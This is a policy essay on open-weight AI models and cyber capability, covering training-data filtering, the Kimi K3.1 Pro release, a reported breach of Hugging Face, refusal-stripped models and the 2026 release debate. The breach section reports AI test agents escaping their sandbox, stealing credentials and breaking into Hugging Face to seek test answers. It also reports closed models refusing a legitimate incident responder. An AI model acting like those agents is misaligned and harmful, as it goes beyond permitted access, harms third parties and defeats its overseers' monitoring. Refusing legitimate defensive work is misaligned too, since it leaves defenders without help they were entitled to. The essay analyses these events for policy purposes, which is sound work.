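O'Brien and colleagues think filtering training data works on precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small share of its documents. Finding software flaws depends more on reading code closely and working out what it will do with unexpected input, and a model learns much of that skill from ordinary code. If a developer removed every hacking guide from the training data, much of the ability would remain. Removing enough code to weaken it further would make the model a poor tool for programmers, who are among its main customers.

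Attackers and defenders also need the same knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that the ability to identify a flaw helps attackers exploit it and defenders repair it. A filter that removes this ability takes it from both. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that filtering fails against adversaries who control open-weight models or develop their own, and that defenders need more offensive skill. If so, a filtered model could leave a small company's security team worse off without hindering a foreign intelligence service.

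The obstacles that protect a filtered biology model are also lower in hacking. Descriptions of flaws and working exploits are widely available, so an attacker would not have to commission a specialist collection. Much of the necessary information comes with the target, as it did in the Firefox experiment. Exploits are also easier to test than work in biology, because a computer can check automatically whether they succeed. This lets a model learn by trial and error, as gpt-oss did on OpenAI's competition puzzles.

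The idea may still work. O'Brien wanted to see whether a filter could remove offensive hacking knowledge without harming a model's other programming skills. He thought it might be difficult, but said he had once thought the same about biology.

Most experiments on removing hacking knowledge have worked on finished models and relied on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice quiz that is a poor guide to whether the removal worked. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that 20 of 128 sampled questions tested harmless computing knowledge, such as which command compresses files. According to *SHRED* (2026), the standard collection of text for models to forget could teach the answers to at most 46% of the questions. That figure is based on shared keywords, and the researchers found the relevant knowledge in only one of five matches they inspected. A model could therefore forget the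 whole collection and still do well on the quiz. The quiz also doesn't test whether a model can build an exploit.

No published experiment appears to have filtered hacking material out of a model's training data and then measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the ability. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive skill as an open question.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

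The closest thing to a real test came from a company, Moonshot AI, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026. Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks while trying to preserve general programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions.

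The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five and did better than its predecessor. A harder test might have shown a larger difference, since the unrestricted version was already close to full marks. Moonshot changed the text and the practice tasks together, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered more. The model was also tested before anyone had tried to teach it what was missing. O'Brien called the results "pretty weak" and feared that headlines about curbs on hacking would hide their weakness.

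Anthropic has tried something similar with a closed model. ITPro quotes the company as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" hacking ability while training Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 was less capable at hacking than Mythos Preview, but the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from those efforts.

Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, may have been an accidental test of filtering. It did far better on general tests than at building exploits. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain the weakness, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and the copied answers would have contained little about hacking. If so, general programming skill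 is not enough for a model to build exploits, and leaving hacking material out of its training data has some effect. But this depends on an allegation, and further training might soon undo the effect, since it quickly made GLM-5.3 better at building exploits than GLM-5.2.

### What partial success would be worth

In the earlier cost illustration, a safeguard in the weights would add the cost of gathering data and retraining the model to the open route. That could deter an individual but not a state.

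The cost per criminal would also fall quickly if whoever restored a filtered model's hacking ability published the result, as people already do with altered models. If the work cost $50,000 and 1,000 criminals used the restored copy, that would come to $50 each. The safeguard would still delay criminals, and defenders could repair flaws in the weeks or months before a restored copy appeared.

Other open models limit the benefit further. Attackers don't need to retrain K3.1 Pro if GLM-5.3 can already do what they want, so one developer's filter matters most when its model would otherwise be the best hacking tool available. Moonshot seems to have had this in mind when it said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Filters would help more if every leading developer of open models used them.

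Casper and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can build in enough resistance to matter. They point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much difficulty an attacker would have in finding the data. Among the other problems they list as unsolved are:

- whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering;
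- whether a model can work out dangerous skills from harmless text;
- how to stop an altered model from using dangerous material that someone supplies;
- which alterations a developer should test to find the worst case.

Progress on filtering is also slow because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering could work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He urged open-weight developers to invest immediately in methods that resist tampering, and said the main obstacle was a lack of scientific understanding, which they could not overcome by scaling up known techniques.

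## Hugging Face: defended by an open model, host to altered ones

Removing hacking knowledge from an open model also takes that knowledge away from people who defend computer systems. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, was one such defender in July 2026, when it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by AI agents. The site also distributes thousands of altered models, including some that their publishers advertise for attacks.

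### The July 2026 breach

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the test's answers.

The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public, and a more capable prototype that it had built only for research. OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers to measure the most the models could do. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the prototype did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents.

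The tests ran on computers without direct internet access. From 8 July, agents got out through an unknown flaw in the program that supplied them with software packages. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and on 11 July they used a malicious dataset to run their own code on Hugging Face's computers. In under 13 hours, they expanded their access from one small part of the system to administrative access across several groups of machines.

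By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for internal services. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. OpenAI reports that the agents altered one private repository, but the change never reached the working site.

Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion. An AI system that sorts its security alerts had flagged the activity, and staff closed the routes in, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Among other improvements, the company later began alerting a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the first response was too slow.

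OpenAI's first statement credited its own security team with discovering the activity. The technical report shows that the alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the compromise of Hugging Face ended, and concerned OpenAI's own network. Staff connected the alert to the compromise the next day, when they contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had already flagged suspicious activity from agents taking the same test, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

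Keeping the weights private did not prevent this breach, because OpenAI was running the models without their usual safeguards. But because the weights were private, OpenAI could shut the prototype down everywhere, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model. OpenAI's records also helped identify the attacker. Hugging Face could not tell from its own logs whether the agents ran on a closed or an open model.

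### Whether closed models refused to help

Hugging Face had about 17,600 recovered actions to go through, spanning roughly four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials that the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first sent the logs, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code, to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The team then analyzed the logs on its own machines with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released about four weeks earlier. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

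Closed models seem to have refused Hugging Face's requests, but the only public evidence comes from Hugging Face itself. It did not publish the blocked requests or name the providers, which The Stack describes only as American. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models when the two companies made contact, but does not say whether OpenAI's models were among those that had refused. It is also unclear whether the models declined or separate filters blocked the requests. If filters were responsible, a provider could fix the problem more easily, by relaxing them for verified customers.

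GLM-5.2 played a narrower role in the defence than some of the coverage implied. It analysed the attack after a separate system had detected it, and Hugging Face did not say which model that system used. The company named Z.ai's published version of GLM-5.2, not an altered copy. The case is therefore evidence that defenders can benefit from open weights, but not that they need models with the refusals removed.

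### What open models offer a defender

The most obvious benefit of using an open model was that no provider could block the work. But a closed model might also have analysed the logs without trouble if Hugging Face had already been in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, to which OpenAI added it after the breach. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model checked and ready on their own machines before an incident. Defenders would also need to join a trusted-access programme in advance, and that requires the provider's approval.

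Privacy is harder for a closed model to match. The logs contained references to stolen credentials, and anything sent to a commercial model goes to another company's computers. With GLM-5.2, neither the credentials nor the attackers' data left Hugging Face. Hugging Face also didn't yet know that the models that had attacked it were OpenAI's. If OpenAI was one of the providers it tried first, Hugging Face was offering evidence to the company responsible for the break-in.

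Running a model privately also makes a defender less dependent on its supplier. A downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer tightens its filters, raises its prices or closes the defender's account. But a defender who wants a better model still needs somebody to release one.

The savings depend on who runs the model. The low prices in AISI's comparison were for hosted services, and using one would mean losing the privacy of self-hosting. Hugging Face already had machines suitable for running the model itself. A reader commenting on its disclosure asked whether smaller victims could manage with a smaller model or would need a costly server. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop AI computers would be enough for GLM-5.2, but neither cited a test.

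Small models built for one job may be more practical for such organisations. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, and Help Net Security reports that they make this work cheaper. It also reports that, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nvidia and other technology companies formed an alliance to promote open models in cybersecurity. Nvidia has a commercial interest in promoting them because organisations that run their own models need chips.

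In a comment that OpenAI published with its account of the breach, Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". He has also argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2's refusals, called this overstated. He said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

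The breach is weak evidence for Delangue's claim about every defender, because Hugging Face employs AI engineers and runs models as part of its business. A hospital does neither, although it could hire a security company that does both. Delangue would need examples of ordinary organisations using open models to stop attacks.

But Papadatos's objection does not quite fit this case either. Hugging Face needed a model that could understand an attack, not one that could carry it out. If developers could release models with only the first ability, the two men would have less to disagree about. Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking ability, which suggests how difficult it is to separate the two.

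ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* points out that safeguards caused trouble twice in the same incident. OpenAI had reduced them for its test, and its agents went much further than it intended. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first still had theirs, which blocked its investigation. Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The experience supports better ways for providers to recognise defenders, with an open model in reserve for when those fail.

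### Who uses altered models

Hugging Face also hosts altered models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by NPR reporter Huo Jingnan, found over 6,000 altered models on the site made with one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. ThreatDown, a security company, counted 822 new models without safeguards in April 2026, up from 75 in July 2025.

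ThreatDown also counted 22 million downloads of such models in 30 days. The number of people downloading them was smaller, because one person may download several models and automated systems can fetch the same files repeatedly. The company relied on publishers' labels, so it would have missed unlabelled altered models.

Much of the growth is due to easier tools. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that altering a model used to require a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but anyone can now do it on a $400 laptop. This can only be true of small models, because such a laptop could not hold GLM-5.2.

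Because these models run on private machines, nobody fully knows how people use them. WYSU gives several examples of harmful or potentially harmful use. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing. On a criminal forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Several people on X said they had used altered models to make pornography, which may be legal.

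Altered models also have legitimate users. Schwartz said that they can help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US research centre on terrorism, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. But he had also seen some respond to violent plans with cheerful encouragement, which he feared could push an isolated person further.

The developer of one popular tool for removing refusals compares AI models to search engines and objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, 何 (2026) reports the developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. But the developer cannot see what people do with the models, and the popularity of sexual role-play in Lin and colleagues' survey suggests that much of the demand comes from neither researchers nor criminals.

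### One model removed

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily break this rule, because the person who removed them may not have had any of these purposes. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company applies the policy. In July, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

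In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same publisher still offered another altered GLM-5.3, without the reference to hacking in its name. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The publisher claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Other publishers were more open about the purpose of their models. One described its version of GLM-5.3 as built for offensive hacking and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. That model appears to break the policy at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. Stokel-Walker asked Hugging Face why it had taken down one such model and left others, but the company did not respond. It may have acted on a complaint, or it may not have noticed the rest.

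Publishers can easily get round a rule about a model's purpose by changing its description. Nobody has published a comparison of the removed GLM-5.3 copy with the one that stayed up, but renaming a model does not make it less useful to an attacker. Even an honest description may not show whether a model is meant for crime, because security testers also use offensive tools.

Hugging Face could pay more attention to a model's capabilities. An altered copy of a small model from 2023 adds little to what criminals already have, whereas an altered GLM-5.3 gives them one of the best open hacking models without its refusals. George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, was concerned about this combination of capability and missing refusals when he told Stokel-Walker that altered models were "certainly problematic". Reviewing altered copies of the few most capable models would be much less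 work than judging all 6,500, and would not affect most hobbyists.

### What removal can achieve

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, called the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but thought that offering the altered models to everyone was different. Taking the collection down would therefore most hinder people who lack the skill to alter a model.

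It could also make the largest models harder to get. Few individuals could afford to send a model the size of GLM-5.2 to thousands of strangers, which Hugging Face does for free. Criminals could still share copies among themselves, but they would have to find a trustworthy source and wait longer for the download.

An incident in November shows the limits of removing models. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model collections on the site. Five were malicious, including two "uncensored" models that carried a program for taking over the user's computer. Hugging Face disabled all five, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times, and a copy of one was still available from another host.

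People who download an altered model want to keep it, whereas those who downloaded those five models had good reason to delete them once they learned of the danger. If Hugging Face takes an altered model down, some users will post it elsewhere. The developer of the tool mentioned above told NPR that he was already working to keep the tool available in case platforms removed altered models. People can recreate deleted models as long as such tools and the original weights remain online.

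Removal is therefore most useful soon after a major release, before many copies exist. It would not stop a skilled gang, but it could give defenders some time against less capable attackers. Banning particular labels would achieve less, because publishers would stop using them and researchers would lose the easiest way to count altered models.

The loss to legitimate users is disputed. Woodward also considers unrestricted models useful defensive tools for security professionals who investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Transformer that the benefits do not justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make possible the popular method of removing refusals, feels torn. He would like something between models that only their developers control and models with almost every restriction removed.

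Hugging Face could also apply that idea to access, by limiting altered copies of the most capable models to verified security researchers. Asking users to accept conditions, as the publisher of the surviving GLM-5.3 copy does, is not enough, because a criminal can accept them too. Verification would not stop an approved user from passing on a copy, but it would end anonymous downloads from the best-known source.

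### Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, may soon become responsible for these decisions. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, for about $12.9 billion. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*, Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer. He said Nvidia could help improve the site's safety and its evaluation of models, but he did not mention altered models or the content policy. DW reports that Delangue is staying on and wants to run an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia. The site can remove dangerous models and remain neutral between developers if it applies the same rules to all of them.

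The purchase could make enforcement better or worse. Nvidia can easily afford more reviewers and has a valuable reputation to protect. But it also earns money when people run models on its chips, whatever the purpose, and stricter rules could drive users to other sites. In its filing on the deal, Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions on Chinese models could seriously harm Hugging Face's business. The altered models that Stokel-Walker described are based on one such model, GLM-5.3.

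Competition law also complicates the removal of models. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a US Justice Department inquiry into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, so if it removed a rival's model, people might suspect that safety was an excuse. If it removed very little to avoid that suspicion, it would own the main public source of altered models while doing almost nothing about them. Hugging Face could help with both problems by publishing its criteria for removal and a reason for each decision, and it could start before the sale goes through.

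## The 2026 dispute over releasing models that can hack

Jensen Huang, whose company is buying the main site for sharing open models, is one of the best-known defenders of releasing them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the argument over open weights as one between Huang and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two already disagreed in July 2026, before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which gave both sides more to argue about.

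### The positions and the interests behind them

On 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity". The letter had 25 signatories at that point, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, and more than 270 by 3 August.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asked US policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. The signatories argued that businesses and universities need advanced models they can afford and control, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers have. They also warned that relying on a few closed models gives a few providers control of critical technology. They conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

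Nvidia would profit from the policy it recommends. The State of AI, a small news site, points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than five large providers would. But the nonprofits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also signed. The security company CrowdStrike signed too, though its head later criticised altered models.

There were reports that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting this to protect its business. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He thought a ban on business use would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good.

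Amodei's main worry was that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, a danger he thought did not depend on whether anyone published the weights. His second worry was misuse, and he thought open models might be riskier than closed ones in that respect. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that train models on huge numbers of answers from a competitor's model, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

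He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. His example came from biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to respond. Software developers can often release a fix within days, so the example is weak evidence about hacking.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies from competition but said this had never been his goal, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who feared that safety rules would entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Lawfare repeats an unnamed source's claim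 that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, so it and the source's claim could both be true.

On 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that an open model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, he linked to GLM-5.3's launch page.

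Brockman spent most of his post advising other companies to give security staff AI agents, deal with the backlog of known flaws, and have an AI system ready in advance to investigate break-ins. He did not ask Z.ai to withhold the weights, and he thought AI might eventually favour defenders. Several of his recommendations were for OpenAI products, though he said competitors' products were worth considering too.

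*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI as a late signatory of the letter that Huang had shared, but Axios reported that the company had also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models. These positions are compatible, because a company can oppose a ban and still consider some releases dangerous. They also suit OpenAI's business, which includes both free open models and restricted hacking tools.

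Z.ai presented its model as protection. According to Axios, the company said that an open world could not have only open attack surfaces and "must also have an open shield." Anthropic's critical tests followed on 29 September.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, had less at stake commercially. In the MIT Technology Review article, published on 13 October, she said that the clearest argument for open models was to prevent a mass concentration of power. She does not think this settles every case, and in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* she discussed how the harms of publishing the most advanced weights might outweigh the benefits. She was also the lead author of an earlier report on releasing highly capable models.

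Some security commentators had already given up on containment. Uren wrote in June 2026 that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thought they should put less effort into strict safeguards and export bans, and more into securing government and company systems.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe was more worried about the loss of visibility. He argued that attackers using closed models risked revealing their methods and targets, and that this risk had helped restrain them until GLM-5.2 gave them a private alternative. Uren's example of a careless hacker who used closed models to break into 14 companies suggests that this risk did not deter everyone. But a state agency has more to lose from exposure, so Saxe may still be right about skilled attackers.

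### The case against release

The case against publishing a model like GLM-5.3 has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release.
2. The safeguards in the weights will not last.
3. The model gives attackers a dangerous ability that they could not otherwise get as easily.
4. Attackers will use it before defenders have repaired enough flaws.

If the likely harm is greater than the benefits, the developer should not publish the weights, at least for now.

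Both sides accept that a released model cannot be withdrawn. The best argument for releasing models anyway is that the danger may be temporary. GPT-J, the model behind the original WormGPT, is still available but would be of little use to a hacker in 2026. GLM-5.3 will also become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find.

Permanence is a stronger reason to test a model first than to withhold it forever. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 and has an 8% chance of causing harm worth 100. On average the developer gains 10 − 8 = 2 by publishing now. Suppose also that a reliable test would show whether the harm will occur, but the delay would cost 1 of the benefits. A developer that waits and publishes only a safe model gains 0.92 × 9 = 8.28 on average. Waiting is much better, even though publishing at once looked worthwhile. But if the developer learns nothing during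 the delay and nobody repairs anything, it gains only 9 − 8 = 1. (These numbers are invented.)

Defenders of open models can point out that the safeguards on closed models fail too. Testers have found hundreds of ways past some of them, and Uren's hacker mostly just had to say that he had permission. However, a provider can repair a closed model. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that people who host an open model can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreaks. Amodei hoped this might change, and mentioned research on new training methods by Anthropic and the company AE Studio.

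People disagree most about how much ability a release gives to attackers. A review described by Princeton Engineering (2024) found very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did, which was a reasonable conclusion about the models of the time. In August 2026, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* still suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had done poorly at building exploits, but GLM-5.3 soon proved much better at it.

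A model can score well on exploit tests without causing many break-ins, and the record of real attacks so far is much less dramatic than the test results. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought the lack of serious attacks publicly attributed to the model weakened the case for banning open models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) had already warned in *Beyond the Binary* against mistaking an absence of catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. A month or two without such misuse is some evidence of safety, but not much.

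Attackers also may not need GLM-5.3. OpenAI wrote in its cybersecurity action plan that criminals can do real harm with mid-level systems. If so, older open models are already dangerous, and a new one adds less to what criminals can do.

The premise about defenders is true only for some organisations. Anthropic's partners had months to use Mythos Preview to look for flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, and a large company with automatic updates benefits from their work almost immediately. Brockman said GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 weaknesses in his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A hospital with old equipment cannot make repairs that quickly, so it could be worse off after a release that leaves most technology companies safer.

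### The case for release

The case for publishing also has four premises:

1. If this developer withholds its model, a rival will soon publish one as good.
2. Defenders gain from open models too.
3. Independent researchers need the weights.
4. Control of advanced AI by a few companies is itself a danger.

On this view, withholding the model gives up its benefits and prevents little harm, so the developer should publish.

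Past open releases support the premise about rivals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models similar to gpt-oss within weeks, without presenting comparable safety tests. Rivals' releases can also undercut restrictions on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Four days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was much weaker at hacking, but GLM-5.3 narrowed the difference that summer.

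The best reply to the argument that a rival will release a similar model anyway is that it matters how soon. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, no other open model was as good at hacking, so Z.ai could not have said that criminals already had an equivalent. Moonshot then tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model. Delaying GLM-5.3 by even a few months would have given defenders more time. Amodei wants testing to apply worldwide, which would remove that excuse, and thinks China might cooperate because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. It is less clear that China would accept the same limits on hacking, since governments use hacking themselves.

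There is good evidence that open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used one when closed models refused to help, and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, described a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused his team's legitimate security requests.

Verified access to closed models could remove much of this advantage, at least for companies that follow Brockman's advice and apply before an attack. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is unresolved. The letter's signatories and Amodei disagreed, and neither side offered measurements.

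Researchers who lack the weights of the most dangerous models can still test defences on weaker open models, or study a strong one under supervision at the developer's offices. However, Tse and colleagues point out that some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, and that testers with a downloaded model can imitate a real attacker more closely. Supervised access also depends on the developer's permission, as METR's review of gpt-oss did. It is valuable for anybody to be able to check the developer's claims about a model that thousands of businesses use.

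Open weights also protect against concentrated power, because no company can take back a copy that someone already has. This protection is limited because few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so everyone else still depends on a developer to publish the next one. Competition law and public oversight could also restrain large companies without giving criminals a hacking tool, but they work slowly and require a government willing to act.

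### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Most of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how soon rivals catch up, how many flaws defenders repair before an open release, and whether attacks increase afterwards. Without better records of which models attackers use, both sides rely partly on their expectations.

Seger's argument is partly about values. Two people could agree on exactly how many break-ins a release would cause and still disagree about whether weakening the largest AI companies would justify them, or whether cheap AI for millions of people would make up for serious losses at a few hospitals.

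Another disagreement about values is over what to do while the facts are unclear. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. When a model's danger is uncertain, as GLM-5.3's was in August, the first rule would allow its release and the second would not. Some disputes that seem to be about the evidence may therefore be about who has the burden of proof.

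### The comparison with security tools

Security researchers argued about openness long before language models existed. Someone who discovers a software flaw can keep it secret, report it to the developer or publish it. A common compromise is to report it privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Publication pressures slow developers and lets other people check whether they are affected. Researchers also share programs that automate attacks, because security testers need to try what a criminal would try. Criminals use these programs too, but many security professionals accept that drawback.

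The letter's signatories applied similar reasoning to AI, writing that open-source software had shown that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". The MIT Technology Review article also reports a comparison with Linux, an open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and repairs.

The comparison holds in important respects. Attackers and defenders need many of the same abilities. Secrecy also tends to fail against skilled attackers, some of whom were exploiting PHP2Shell before it was announced publicly. Z.ai's delay resembled the usual way of reporting a flaw, since its partners could get software repaired before everyone had the model.

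But users can protect themselves from a published flaw by installing a patch. No patch can make a published model harmless, because attackers can keep using it to find new flaws, including in software that hasn't been written yet. Defenders can search with the same model and may find those flaws first, but they have to keep doing so.

The Linux comparison has a more basic problem. When volunteers fix a flaw in Linux, its users become safer. But a model that builds exploits is doing what a criminal wants, so the criminal has no reason to install a safer version. Outsiders can still find other faults in an open model, such as bias or a hidden backdoor, but they cannot read its weights as a programmer reads source code.

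A traditional attack program also leaves more to its user, who has to choose a suitable technique and adapt it to the target. An AI agent can do much of this work, so it could make serious attacks possible for more people. Forum studies had found little sign of this among beginners by the summer of 2026.

The case for release is stronger for a general-purpose model than for an attack program because most people have a use only for the model. GLM-5.3 also writes ordinary software, so withholding it would affect far more people than withholding a security tool. For the same reason, the comparison with publishing nuclear designs, which also came up in Seger's interview, exaggerates the case for secrecy.

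On balance, the security profession's experience gives more support to publishing after defenders have had time to prepare than to publishing immediately, because much of the profession already treats advance notice as good practice.

### Proposals for conditional release

Several proposals would allow open weights under conditions. The simplest is a **set lag**, which would make developers wait a fixed time after a closed model first reached the same ability before releasing weights. In Anthropic's browser test, GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview, which selected organisations received in April. A six-month lag counted from April would have delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights from late August to October. Counted from 9 June, when the public first got a model of that class, the lag would have delayed it to December.

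A fixed waiting period is predictable and leaves little room for a company to argue that its own model is safe. It would have had little effect before 2026, because AISI estimates that most open models of 2025 trailed closed models by at least that long. Now that the lag is shorter, the rule would delay more releases. But the earlier calculation suggests that a waiting period helps only if people use it to repair flaws. The rule would also give closed developers some control over their open competitors, because the waiting period would start only when a closed developer released a model.

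**Staged release** means giving a model to more people as evidence of its safety accumulates. MIT Technology Review found that many experts support this. It works best when each stage depends on a test result rather than on a date announced in advance, as Z.ai's was.

Under **tiered access**, by contrast, some users may never get the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give certain weights only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases do with their data. Researchers would keep much of the benefit, but one careless or dishonest user could leak the weights, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. The small security teams that Z.ai said it wanted to help are the most likely to be left out.

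**Capability thresholds** tie restrictions to what a model can do. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) proposes restricting specific abilities, such as consistently building exploits for critical flaws, while leaving the rest of the model open. He also suggests protecting developers from some legal liability if they test carefully and report the results. As part of his evidence, he cited Xanthorox as a model built for crime and run on private machines, but Google later found that it ran on commercial services.

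Thresholds depend on good tests. The first test run of GLM-5.3 in Japan was faulty, and its result would have fallen below almost any threshold. A developer that wanted to publish the model would have little reason to look for such a mistake, which is an argument for having someone else run the test.

**Spending on defence** does not require developers to agree on anything, and it also protects against closed models and human hackers. Uren and Brockman both emphasise it, though they disagree about how much restricting access can achieve. Özcan and colleagues want security standards for power grids and other essential services to account for attackers who use AI. Organisations that have neither money nor security staff are hard to reach. Defence spending also takes years to have its full effect, while GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2.

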